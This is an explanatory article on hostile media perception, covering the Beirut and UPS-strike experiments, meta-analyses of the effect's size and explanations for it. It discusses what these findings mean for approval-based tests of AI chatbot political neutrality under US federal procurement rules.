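# Hostile media perception and the use of group approval to test AI neutrality

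## What is hostile media perception, and what is an approval-based test of neutrality?

Hostile media perception is the tendency of people on each side of a dispute to see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Suppose a newspaper report on a proposed gun-control law gives supporters and opponents the same number of paragraphs, quotes one expert for each side, and offers no verdict. A supporter of the law comes away convinced that the paper has sided with gun owners, while an opponent is convinced that it is campaigning for the law. Researchers at Stanford University recorded this pattern in 1985 with television coverage of the Middle East, and others have since found it on many other subjects.

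Hostile media perception complicates asking the public whether a news report or an AI chatbot's answer is neutral, which seems a natural check when experts themselves take sides on the subject. A reader's verdict depends on the reader as well as on the text. If committed readers find bias in a balanced article, their complaints are poor evidence that the article is slanted. It is then unclear how much their approval, or an equal number of complaints from each side, can show that an article is neutral.

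### Absolute and relative forms

The readers are partisans, here meaning people with a settled position on the issue, whether or not it follows party lines. Someone who campaigns against animal experiments is a partisan on that subject no matter how she votes. Many researchers call the phenomenon the "hostile media effect." According to the chapter on the subject in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, "perception" is probably the better word, because the term describes how an audience responds to coverage, not something the media do to the audience.

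A scale from −5 to +5 can show the difference between the two forms. On this scale, 0 is balanced, positive numbers favor the gun law and negative numbers favor its opponents. A text's perceived slant is the direction and degree in which raters say it leans. The newspaper report above has an actual slant of 0. If supporters of the law rate it at −1.5 on average and opponents rate it at +1.5, each group sees the report as favoring the other side. This is hostile media perception in its original, absolute form. A group's perceptual shift, written *h*, is the distance between its average rating and the text's actual slant. Here *h* is 1.5 for both groups.

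An editorial that openly backs the law might have an actual slant of +3. With the same shift, supporters rate it at +1.5 and opponents at +4.5. Both groups agree that it favors the law, but supporters think it does so less than opponents do. This is relative hostile media perception, the weaker form, in which each side sees a text as less friendly to itself than the other side does, even if both agree which way it leans. Readers are as far off here as in the previous example, so the different result comes from the text alone. When both groups shift by the same *h*, they accuse a text of opposite biases only if *h* is larger than the text's distance from zero.

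The relative form is easier to establish because a researcher needs only to show a gap between the two groups' perceptions. To demonstrate the absolute form with a balanced text, the researcher also needs grounds for calling the text balanced that are independent of the partisans. These might be a count of arguments under fixed rules or the judgment of people with no stake in the issue, though either can be disputed. A researcher cannot tell from the gap alone which group's perception is less accurate, because the groups may shift by different amounts, and one may not shift at all.

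### Distrust and justified complaints

In hostile media perception, readers on opposing sides of an issue each see the same text as biased against their own side. This is easy to confuse with general distrust of the media, which doesn't depend on the reader's side. A person who thinks that no newspaper is reliable will distrust every article, including those that support her own views.

In practice, a general belief that the media are biased and the perception of hostility in specific coverage reinforce each other. The handbook chapter cites several studies in which people who already believed the media to be biased saw more hostility in specific coverage, and others in which people generalized from a few stories on one issue to the media as a whole. It also cites Eveland and Shah (2003), who found that Republicans in the United States were more likely than Democrats to perceive a hostile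 bias. They connected the difference to conservative politicians' complaints about the press and to conversations among like-minded people. This is one reason to doubt that *h* is the same on both sides.

Some complaints of bias are correct. If a report has a slant of −3, supporters of the gun law who call it hostile have read it accurately, and only the part of their rating beyond −3 counts as perceptual shift. At most one of two opposite complaints about a text can be right, because a text cannot lean both ways on the same scale. For example, a report with a slant of +1 slightly favors the law. If both groups shifted by 1.5, supporters would rate it −0.5 and opponents would rate it +2.5. Both sides would object, but only the opponents would be right about the direction.

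The handbook chapter notes that content analyses, in which researchers code coverage by fixed rules, have not found a systematic bias in the news media, although people often claim bias in contradictory directions. This finding supports the view that much perceived bias comes from the audience, but it is weaker evidence about any single article, because slants in different stories can cancel out across a large sample.

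### Assimilation and contrast

People's own views can distort how they read mixed material. Psychologists call it assimilation when people read the material as closer to their own view than it is, and contrast when they read it as further away. Hostile media perception is a form of contrast.

Hostile media perception looked like an exception to earlier findings when researchers first reported it. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper had found that people with strong opinions treat mixed evidence as support for what they already believe, a tendency known as biased assimilation. That result suggested that balanced news coverage would please both sides, since each would find its own case confirmed. Six years later, Vallone, Ross and Lepper reported that people with similarly strong opinions saw such coverage as biased against their own side.

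The findings are compatible if readers bring different questions to the two kinds of material. Someone reading a research summary may mainly ask what it means for her own opinion, and she has a motive to find support there. Someone watching the evening news may ask how it will affect millions of other viewers' opinions, and she has a motive to look for danger. According to the handbook chapter, researchers have come to associate hostile perceptions with sources that seem able to influence a wide public, and assimilation with sources that do not. Perceived reach is the technical term for how large an audience a reader believes a text will influence.

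Besides perceived reach, researchers study source cues, meaning information about who wrote or published a text, such as a newspaper's name or a label reading "AI-written." They also study involvement, which is how much an issue matters to a reader. Different researchers have measured involvement through the reader's values, the personal consequences at stake, membership in a group, or emotional arousal, so results that depend on "involvement" are not always about the same thing.

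### Tests that rely on opposed readers

An approval-based neutrality test uses ratings from groups with opposed views to infer whether a text is neutral. The term covers three procedures that give people different tasks.

- **Slant ratings.** People from both sides say which way a text leans and how far. The tester treats the text as neutral if the ratings center on the midpoint, or if neither side sees much of a lean.
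- **Approval ratings.** People from both sides say whether they approve of the text, or whether they find it fair. The tester looks for approval that is high and roughly equal across the groups.
- **Equal complaints.** An editor or a company receives about as many accusations of bias from one side as from the other and takes this as proof of balance. This needs no survey at all.

Researchers have used both kinds of rating on AI systems. Westwood and colleagues asked Americans in 2025 whether chatbot answers favored Democrats or Republicans. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked people on each side of an issue whether they approved of an answer. They propose defining neutrality as "maximum equal approval". Under this definition, the neutral answer is the one that both sides approve of equally and that no other answer can improve on for one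 side without lowering the other side's approval.

A text can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. As Stray and colleagues note, a chatbot that refuses to discuss abortion shows no slant, but its refusal may satisfy nobody. A reader can also approve of an answer because she recognizes that it leans her way. Another weakness of complaints is that they come only from people who bother to complain, so the totals depend on how many users each side has and how easily those users take offense.

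All three are appealing because nobody has to decide in advance where the middle lies. Any expert panel or coding scheme for balance builds in somebody's view of which arguments deserve space, and the losing side can contest that view. A test based on ratings leaves the judgment to the people who disagree. It also doesn't depend on the American division between liberals and conservatives, because Stray and colleagues sort people by their position on each issue. The same method can therefore work in another country or on a dispute that cuts across parties.

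They also have a practical reason for wanting such a test. Drawing on work about mediation, they argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, and that one source of information that everyone trusts is better than several that are each trusted by only one side. They also cite experiments in which conversations with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, changed people's political attitudes. In one experiment, this happened even though nobody had intended the model to persuade anyone.

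### Who wants neutrality certified

US federal purchasing policy has called for neutral AI since July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order directs agencies to buy only language models built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles." The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Trump's stated reason was that ideological agendas had made AI products inaccurate, and his examples included an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers.

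The order applies to the language models that agencies procure, which is a narrower scope than the mandate for all government contractors that Stray and colleagues describe. The president wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private marketplace. A vendor can meet the part of the neutrality principle about openness on ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications or evaluations.

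On December 11, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every vendor of a language model must supply an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the product, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that need more assurance may request the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as a test with pairs of prompts that match except for their political side. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

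Agencies have since written their own terms, which do not all define neutrality the same way. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a procurement letter dated May 8, contains a contract clause under which an AI system must "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This standard is stricter than the one in the president's order because it concerns what the system does, so a developer with no partisan intentions could still break it. Contractors must run documented tests for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and the department can withhold payment from those who fail to correct a violation.

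The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, softened its standard AI clause after companies objected, dropping most references to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and the government keeps the right to run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content." The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). The next day, the Pentagon's procurement policy office issued templates that apply the two original principles to military purchases, and its director told buyers they must comply with the White House directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance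 on AI procurements*).

Federal buyers therefore need some way to tell whether a model is neutral, but the government has not settled on one. Neither the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) nor the Department of Energy tells vendors to have people with opposing views rate a model's answers. The reporting channels will produce complaints from users, but OMB does not explain how to interpret complaints from both sides.

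OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published work on the political neutrality of their models, and Stray and colleagues write that companies have tuned their models against such measures since the order. They fault the companies for considering only a liberal–conservative slant, not rigorously defining terms such as "balance" and "bias", and not using human raters. Stray and colleagues instead ask people who disagree about an issue to judge the answers, but such people may also see a balanced newspaper report as hostile.

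## What did the first experiments find, and how large is the effect?

Some of the earliest evidence for hostile media perception came from readers' letters to *Time* about an article it ran on Ronald Reagan, the Republican candidate, before the 1980 US presidential election. One reader called the article a "slick hatchet job," while another asked why the magazine hadn't simply endorsed him. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper quote both letters but put little weight on them, partly because some people complain only to get better treatment.

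To get evidence beyond letters, the three Stanford psychologists telephoned 160 registered voters three days before the election. Of these voters, 66% said that the media had generally been fair and impartial. Among those who saw favoritism, 89% said that it worked against their own candidate: 83% of President Jimmy Carter's supporters in this group thought the media favored Reagan, and 96% of Reagan's supporters thought the media favored Carter. The percentages for favoritism are based on few people, since only about 54 voters did not call the media fair. The voters had also seen different coverage, and Vallone and colleagues suggest that some of those who called the media fair may mostly have followed coverage that suited them.

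After the election, the researchers gave Carter and Reagan supporters the same newspaper and magazine articles to rate. This time they found no general tendency to see hostile rather than friendly bias. Few participants felt strongly about either man, and the election no longer mattered to most of them. Vallone and colleagues took some comfort in the null result because it showed that their questions did not automatically produce hostile ratings. It was also an early sign that a mild preference for one side may not be enough to produce the effect. But the researchers give no figures for these pilot studies, so it is hard to tell whether the effect was absent or just too small to detect.

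### The Beirut experiment

They then looked for an issue that aroused stronger feelings. In September 1982, the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, and Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. American television covered the killings heavily, and much of the coverage dealt with how far Israel was responsible.

Over the next six weeks, Vallone and colleagues recruited 144 Stanford students from introductory psychology classes and from pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Before watching anything, 68 students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as neutral or mixed. The groups already disagreed about the facts. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, while the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%.

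All of the students watched the same 36 minutes of news, made up of six segments from ABC, CBS and NBC. The researchers had picked these segments because they had the most detail and footage, not because anyone had judged them to be balanced. Students watched in groups of six to twelve, usually with all three viewpoints in the room, and then filled in a questionnaire. These were their average answers to the main questions:

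| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral or mixed | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Personal views of the programs' editors (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
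| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The first row shows the classic result, in which each group of partisans rated the programs as biased against its own side. The two groups' average ratings differed by almost half the length of the scale, a gap that would almost never arise by chance (p < .001). Pro-Israeli students also said the programs blamed Israel for things the programs would have excused in another country.

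The two groups also disagreed about what the programs contained. Pro-Arab students reported more favorable than unfavorable references to Israel, while pro-Israeli students reported more than three times as many unfavorable references as favorable ones. Vallone and colleagues concluded that the groups disagreed partly because they applied different standards of fairness and partly because they perceived or remembered the programs differently.

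Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side. A later study of the same conflict gives some reason to doubt these predictions. Perloff (1989) showed nonpartisan students the same news footage of the war in Lebanon that his pro-Arab and pro-Israeli participants had watched. The footage did not change the nonpartisans' attitudes toward Israel or the Palestine Liberation Organization.

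Students who said they knew more about the conflict tended to see more bias against their own side. Among pro-Israeli students, self-rated knowledge had a correlation of .31 with perceived bias against Israel. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Among pro-Arab students the correlation was −.41, meaning that those who rated their knowledge higher tended to see more bias in Israel's favor. This is a problem for any neutrality test that recruits well-informed partisans on the theory that they will be better judges, because in this experiment they disagreed most.

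The researchers also gave the students a 16-question factual quiz, but its scoring was questionable because it included disputed facts. Quiz scores showed the same pattern, with generally weaker statistical support. Students who claimed more knowledge also tended to be more emotionally involved (a correlation of .74), so the experiment could not cleanly separate the effect of knowing about the conflict from that of caring about it.

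### Which group misread the coverage?

Vallone and colleagues state that they had no measure of objective truth or fairness, and they left it to others to analyze the content of the programs. The ratings show that at least one group was wrong about the direction of the slant, but they show that both groups saw too much hostility only if the actual slant lay between 2.9 and 6.7.

The size of each group's perceptual shift, *h*, depends on where in that range the programs fell. If they were perfectly fair, at 5, the pro-Israeli students shifted by 2.1 points and the pro-Arab students by 1.7. If the neutral students were right and the programs deserved a 3.8, the shifts were 0.9 and 2.9 points. The same data are therefore consistent with both groups being about equally far off, or with the pro-Arab students being about three times as far off as the pro-Israeli students.

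On every question, the neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students. Vallone and colleagues caution against taking this as proof that the pro-Israeli side's complaints were justified. They argue that American opinion had generally favored Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have been more pro-Israeli than they realized. Also, only the neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict saw the coverage as the pro-Israeli group did, while the more knowledgeable ones held views about midway between the two partisan groups.

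This second point supports the view that both sides misjudged the programs, but it is based on about half of a group of 49 students. Vallone and colleagues also acknowledge that nonpartisans are not necessarily more accurate than partisans.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Nine years later, *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments* (Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken, 1994) tested whether the result would hold for a domestic dispute. People on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and of the abortion debate watched television coverage of both issues. Partisans on the Middle East again judged the coverage to be biased against them. Partisans on abortion did so much less consistently, even though abortion is one of the most divisive issues in American politics.

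Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken found that people's existing beliefs about media bias, together with their attitudes on the issue, helped explain their judgments. They also found that participants tended to classify specific items in the coverage in a direction favorable to their own side, which works against hostile perception. This fits poorly with the Beirut experiment, in which each side reported mostly unfavorable references to the cause it supported.

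Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002), in *Hostile Media Perceptions*, studied people with more at stake than most students have. On August 4, 1997, 185,000 members of the Teamsters union went on strike at the delivery company United Parcel Service (UPS) over wages, full-time jobs and pensions. The researchers surveyed both sides after negotiators reached a tentative agreement but before union members voted on it. They received completed questionnaires from 84 UPS managers and staff and 51 Teamsters. The comparison group was 54 university students who favored neither side.

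Unlike the Beirut researchers, Christen and colleagues wrote their own article, so they could control its balance. They assembled it from published reports and laid it out as an Associated Press story clipped from the *Los Angeles Times*. They gave each side's position about the same amount of space and put each first equally often. In a trial run with 20 students, those who were neutral toward both parties saw the article as unbiased.

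Participants rated the article's bias toward each party on a scale from −5 (biased against) to +5 (biased in favor), with 0 meaning no bias. The UPS group rated it +1.2 toward the Teamsters and −1.0 toward UPS. The Teamsters rated it −1.1 toward their own union and +1.1 toward the company. The comparison students rated it +0.4 toward the Teamsters and −0.4 toward UPS, and neither figure differed significantly from zero.

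This is better evidence for the absolute form of hostile media perception than the Beirut experiment, because there is independent evidence that the article was balanced. The shifts were smaller, about one point on an 11-point scale. Only about half of the Teamsters who agreed to take part returned the questionnaire. If those with the strongest feelings were the most likely to reply, the Teamsters' average may overstate how hostile the article seemed to union members in general.

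Students who had a preference in the strike but no part in it showed the opposite of hostile media perception. Those who sided with the Teamsters thought the article favored the Teamsters (+0.67), and those who sided with UPS thought it favored UPS (+0.94). The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, so this is not good evidence that the effect reverses. It does show that the article, which both sides in the strike found hostile, did not seem hostile to everyone who had picked a side.

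Christen and colleagues think that belonging to an organization engaged in a dispute matters more than the strength of a person's opinion, and that this helps explain the earlier results. Researchers who recruited members of partisan student associations found a strong effect, while Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken, who classified students by their attitudes alone, found a weak one on abortion. The explanation is plausible, but the strike study can't show that membership was the cause, because UPS managers and delivery drivers differed from the students in many other ways and the outcome affected their pay and working lives. Membership also doesn't explain why Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken's Middle East partisans did show the effect.

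The strike study also tested whether people who see news coverage as hostile conclude that the public has turned against them, and found that they did not. The Teamsters estimated that 69% of Americans supported the strike, while the UPS group estimated 51%. A Gallup poll at the time put support for the strikers at 55%. Each side thought the article favored its opponents, yet its estimate of public opinion leaned toward its own view. Vallone's students had predicted how a neutral audience would react to particular programs, not where the public stood. Even so, Christen and colleagues argue that their result casts doubt on the idea that hostile-seeming news makes partisans feel outnumbered.

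### How large the effect is on average

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated the average size of the effect. Hansen and Kim (2011) combined 34 studies and found an average correlation of r = .296 (95% confidence interval .223 to .367). *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, combined 46 results from 23 studies and found an average of g = 0.67 (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). Krismer preregistered the thesis by setting out the plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method for the result it gives.

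The *r* is the correlation between the side a person is on and how that person rates the coverage. Its square, about 9%, is the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with people's sides.

The *g*, known as Hedges' *g*, measures the gap between the two sides' average ratings. Since different studies use different scales, the researcher divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings typically spread within each group:

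g ≈ (average rating of one side − average rating of the other side) / standard deviation within the groups

In the UPS strike study, for example, the two sides' average answers to the question about bias toward the Teamsters were +1.2 and −1.1, a gap of 2.3 points. Ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation and applying a small correction for sample size gives the effect size of 1.46 that Krismer reports. The other bias question in the same study gives 1.31, and the Beirut experiment gives 2.24.

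Another way to understand these numbers is to imagine a randomly chosen supporter and opponent of a gun law rating the same article. Without hostile media perception, the opponent would rate the article as more favorable to the law than the supporter would half of the time. With the average effect (*g* = 0.67), and ratings that follow a bell curve, this would happen about 68% of the time. With the Beirut experiment's 2.24, it would be about 94%. The average effect is large enough to matter, but many readers don't fit the pattern.

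The two averages are closer than they look. For groups of equal size, the formula g ≈ 2r / √(1 − r²) converts the correlation of .296 to a g of about 0.62. Krismer also describes the two results as comparable. However, they are not independent, because both averages include 12 of the same studies.

Krismer had several objections to Hansen and Kim's earlier meta-analysis. To test what makes the effect larger or smaller, Hansen and Kim used a type of regression that gives small studies as much weight as large ones. They also did not report using a standard transformation that statisticians recommend before averaging correlations. These are real weaknesses, but the regression problem mainly affects the findings about why results vary, not the overall average, and the transformation changes little for correlations near .3.

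The more serious objection is that Hansen and Kim mixed different kinds of evidence. Some of the studies they included were surveys that asked people about media coverage in general, so the two sides may have had different coverage in mind. Others measured how much bias people saw without recording which side they thought it favored. One of these compared Republicans' and Democrats' views of Fox News, CNN and *The Daily Show*. In such a study, a conservative and a liberal could both call a program "very biased" because they agree about which side it favors.

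Krismer therefore accepted only studies in which two opposing groups judged the same specific material on a scale from bias toward one side to bias toward the other. Of 1,160 records, 23 studies qualified. These rules make the average easier to interpret, but it leaves out some relevant evidence. Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken's study is missing because their paper did not report the figures needed to calculate an effect size, so their weak result on abortion did not lower the average of 0.67.

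An average can also be too high if researchers publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. Krismer included dissertations and other unpublished work to reduce this problem, and ran four statistical checks for it. The first showed that significant results did not cluster just below the usual threshold of p = .05, as they might if researchers had adjusted their analyses to make weak findings significant. Of the significant results, 82% were at or below .01. The second, Egger's test, showed no significant tendency for less precise studies to report larger effects. The other two, which model how selective publication would distort the results, also showed no evidence of this bias.

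Krismer warns against reading too much into this. Many of the 46 effects came from pretests or secondary questions, which probably had little influence on whether a journal accepted the paper. Tests for publication bias depend on that influence, so they may have had little to detect. This also makes the average slightly more trustworthy, because researchers had little reason to withhold a study over the result of a secondary question.

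### How much the effect varies

The range to expect in a new study is much wider than the confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93, which describes only the uncertainty about the average. In Krismer's data, individual results ran from −0.49, where the two sides' ratings differed in the opposite direction to hostile perception, to 2.24 in the Beirut experiment. Eighteen of the 46 results were not statistically significant. About 80% of the variation came from differences between studies, and only about 8% came from random error due to limited samples.

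For an approval-based neutrality test, this variation is a bigger obstacle than the size of the average. If every pair of opposed groups differed by 0.67 standard deviations when reading a balanced text, a tester could allow for that amount. But a tester can't look up the difference for a new topic and new raters, and it might be close to zero or more than three times the average.

Krismer also compared the two forms of the effect and found an average of 0.83 for the absolute form and 0.35 for the relative form. The difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests in the thesis, and it is partly a product of the sorting method. Krismer classified a result as absolute if the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, whether or not the text was balanced. Groups that are far apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides, so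 larger effects tended to be classified as absolute. The comparison therefore does not show that balanced texts provoke more disagreement than slanted ones.

Year of publication was the only factor that Krismer found to be significantly related to the size of the effect, with newer studies reporting smaller effects. The fitted decline was about 0.06 a year, enough to eliminate the average effect in little more than a decade. That rate is doubtful because the Beirut experiment, which produced the largest effect in the set and is the only study from before 2001, strongly influences the trend line. The experiment was also unusual because the researchers had sought out a bitter conflict and recruited activists after milder material had failed.

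Shrinking effects are common in media research. *Is time of the essence?* (2026), an analysis of seven major theories of media effects with data from 525,670 participants, reports that effect sizes have declined over time while becoming more statistically significant. It lists changes in research methods and in media technology as likely reasons. Either could apply to hostile media perception, but the general trend doesn't show which one does, or how much of the decline in that effect comes from a single dramatic study in 1985.

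More recent experiments suggest that the effect persists. The two studies in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (in print 2023) used photographs of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict instead of news reports. Supporters of each side saw a balanced series of pictures as biased toward the other side. When the pictures clearly favored one side, the relative form of the effect appeared. These results extend the original finding to material without text, but only for a conflict that had already produced some of the strongest results.

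Evidence from American party politics is more mixed. Kaufhold (2024) ran an experiment with a national panel of 1,332 people (40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents), who saw partisan news sources (Fox News and MSNBC) and partisan content. Partisans perceived content from the opposing side as hostile, but not the outlets themselves. Since that content was partisan, at least some of the hostility they perceived was probably real.

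## Why do opposing readers see opposite bias in one text?

A supporter of the gun-control law might call a balanced report on it hostile for several reasons. She might agree that the report gives both sides equal space but think the opponents' claims deserve less. She might take a plain statement of how many guns people own as a point for the opponents. Or she might read every sentence as a neutral person would but later remember mostly the opponents' quotes.

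Psychologists call these explanations different standards, selective categorization and selective recall. They have been in use for decades, and *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* (Du, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as the ones researchers commonly use. All three could operate at once, but they lead to different predictions about how readers will describe a text's content, as opposed to its fairness.

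### Different standards of fairness

Vallone and colleagues derived the idea of different standards from biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view and pick holes in evidence against it. People who have done this for years will conclude that most of the good evidence is on their side, so a report that divides its space evenly looks to them like a distorted sample of what is known. The researchers describe one side as believing that the truth is black and the other that it is white, so both object to an account that paints it gray.

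If this is right, two opposed readers could describe a text's content identically and still disagree about its bias. Vallone and colleagues checked this using the students' answers about the content of the Beirut programs. They used an analysis of covariance, which estimates how far two groups would differ if both had reported the same content.

The gap in perceived bias shrank but did not disappear. The F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, fell from 98.70 before the adjustment to 30.89 after it, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the second test left out the neutral students. A value of 30.89 would still almost never arise by chance. The students' more specific complaints, such as how much attention the programs paid to Israel's role, also remained.

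Vallone and colleagues called these results unequivocal, but their analysis infers a difference in standards from whatever the students' descriptions of the content fail to explain. A student's estimate of the percentage of favorable references, made after 36 minutes of television, is a rough measure of what that student perceived. Adjusting for it therefore removes only part of the difference in perception, and the analysis counts the rest as a difference in standards.

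Perceived bias was consistently linked more strongly to knowledge than to emotional involvement, which offers some further support for this explanation. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know more about a dispute have more to compare the coverage with. A student who can list ten arguments for her side will notice that a short news segment left out eight of them.

### Selective categorization and selective recall

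Different standards cannot easily explain why each group expected the programs to turn neutral viewers against its side. A partisan who thinks the coverage is evenly divided and the truth favors her should expect neutral viewers to come around to her view. Vallone and colleagues used this as part of their case that the groups also perceived or remembered the programs differently, but they could not tell how. The students might have paid more attention when the programs criticized their side, or remembered the criticism because it annoyed them that nobody answered it forcefully.

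The researchers compared their result with a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril, who showed Dartmouth and Princeton supporters a film of a rough football game between their teams. Princeton fans saw a series of Dartmouth fouls with occasional retaliation by Princeton, and Dartmouth fans saw the reverse. Partisans watching the news also see different things in the same footage, but each group thinks the coverage portrays its own side as the villain.

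Selective categorization is one possible explanation. *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* traces the idea to social judgment theory, which holds that people have a range of statements they reject and that this range is wider for people who are highly involved in an issue. A sentence that a mild supporter of the gun law reads as neutral may fall inside a campaigner's range of rejection, so the campaigner counts it as hostile. If this explanation is right, opposing partisans should label the same sentence in opposite ways, whereas under selective recall they should agree about a sentence in front of them but remember different sentences later.

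Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) tested all three explanations with 87 supporters and 63 opponents of genetically modified food. They found evidence of both selective categorization and different standards, but only selective categorization appeared to explain why the two sides saw opposite bias.

The handbook chapter cites two later studies with the same result, Gunther and Liebhart (2006) and Reid (2012), and describes this newer research as using a more stringent test than the early work. The evidence now leans toward selective categorization, though there are reasons not to treat the question as closed:

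- The researchers did not mean quite the same thing by different standards. For Schmitt and colleagues, it meant dismissing information that favors the other side as invalid or irrelevant. Vallone and colleagues had a broader idea, which covered any belief that a fair account would look different.
- A sample of 150 people in one dispute can show that categorization matters more easily than it can show that standards don't.
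- Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken found the opposite tendency, with participants classifying items in their own side's favor.

The direction of cause is also unclear, because a reader who has already decided that an article is hostile may label its sentences to match. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, found some evidence of this in an online experiment with 102 Americans. Participants read a *New York Times* report of a knife attack on Israelis, which Litovsky had judged to be free of obvious bias. One group first rated eight specific features, such as the wording, the headline and any missing facts, with the article in front of them. They then answered five general questions about its fairness and its author without access to the article. The other group answered the general questions first.

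Participants saw less bias in specific features of the article than in the article as a whole. They found more bias in those features when they answered the general questions first. In this experiment, their overall verdict influenced how they judged the details. If the same thing happens in other studies, readers may label individual sentences hostile partly because they already think the whole text is biased.

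Selective recall predicts the lower ratings with the article at hand, since readers who can look at the text don't have to rely on memory. But Litovsky changed both the kind of question and access to the article, so either change could be responsible. Her questions also measured any perceived lack of objectivity, whether or not it hurt one side. When participants who reported bias had to say which side it hurt, an average of about 20% of the answers were "neither." She concludes that the exact process behind hostile media perception remains uncertain because few studies have tested it directly.

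Eye tracking could show whether partisans look longer at the parts of a text or video that criticize their side. Du and colleagues recorded the gaze of 62 Korean and 62 Chinese students as they watched two TikTok news posts about the war in Ukraine, one from each country. Korean students spent much longer looking at military images in both clips. This shows that groups can attend to different parts of the same video, but not whether that leads them to see different bias. The students rated the news outlets rather than the bias of each clip, and viewing time doesn't reveal how they interpreted the images.

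### How careful reasoning can produce the same result

Unlike the previous explanations, one proposed by economists assumes that everybody reasons correctly. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) consider a reader who does not know how reliable a source is. If the source contradicts something she has good reason to believe, she should conclude that it is probably less reliable than she had thought. A reader with the opposite belief should raise his opinion of the same source.

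Suppose that a good source is always right, that a poor source guesses by tossing a coin, and that readers think a new source is equally likely to be good or poor. The source reports that some claim, X, is false. For a reader who believes X with probability *p*, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives:

P(good source | report of "not X") = 0.5(1 − p) / [0.5(1 − p) + 0.5 × 0.5] = (1 − p) / (1.5 − p)

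The numerator is the chance that the source is good and X is false, the only case in which a good source would publish this report. The denominator adds the chance that a poor source published it by luck. Two readers started with the same opinion of the source and applied the same rule to the same report, but the one who was 90% sure of X now gives the source a 17% chance of being good, while the one who was only 10% sure gives it a 64% chance.

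The report also makes both readers less confident in X. The first drops from 90% to 75%, and the second from 10% to about 4%. A reader can therefore think poorly of a source and still move toward its conclusion.

This example produces one satisfied reader and one dissatisfied reader. It needs sources that lean if both readers are to accuse a balanced report of bias in opposite directions. Suppose the evidence on the gun law may favor it, be mixed, or go against it, and three kinds of source are equally common. An accurate source reports the evidence as it is. A source that leans toward the law shifts its report one step in the law's favor where it can, and a source that leans toward the opponents shifts its report one step the other way where it can. A new source reports that the evidence is mixed.

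Suppose a source calls the evidence on a law mixed. A supporter of the law believes there is an 80% chance that the evidence favors the law, a 15% chance that it is mixed and a 5% chance that it goes against the law. If the evidence favors the law, only a source leaning toward the opponents would call it mixed. Given her beliefs, she correctly concludes that there is an 80% chance that the source leans against her side and a 15% chance that it is accurate. An opponent with the reverse beliefs concludes that there is an 80% chance that the source leans toward the law. Someone who is 80% sure that the evidence is mixed concludes that there is an 80% chance that the source is accurate.

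In this example, the readers judge the source only by what they already believe about the law. Their verdicts would be the same whether or not the evidence was mixed, so an outsider who saw only the verdicts would learn nothing about the source's accuracy.

Gentzkow and Shapiro were mainly interested in how this affects publishers. If readers take agreement as a sign of quality, an outlet that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to slant its reports toward what its customers already believe. The incentive is weaker when readers can later find out what was true.

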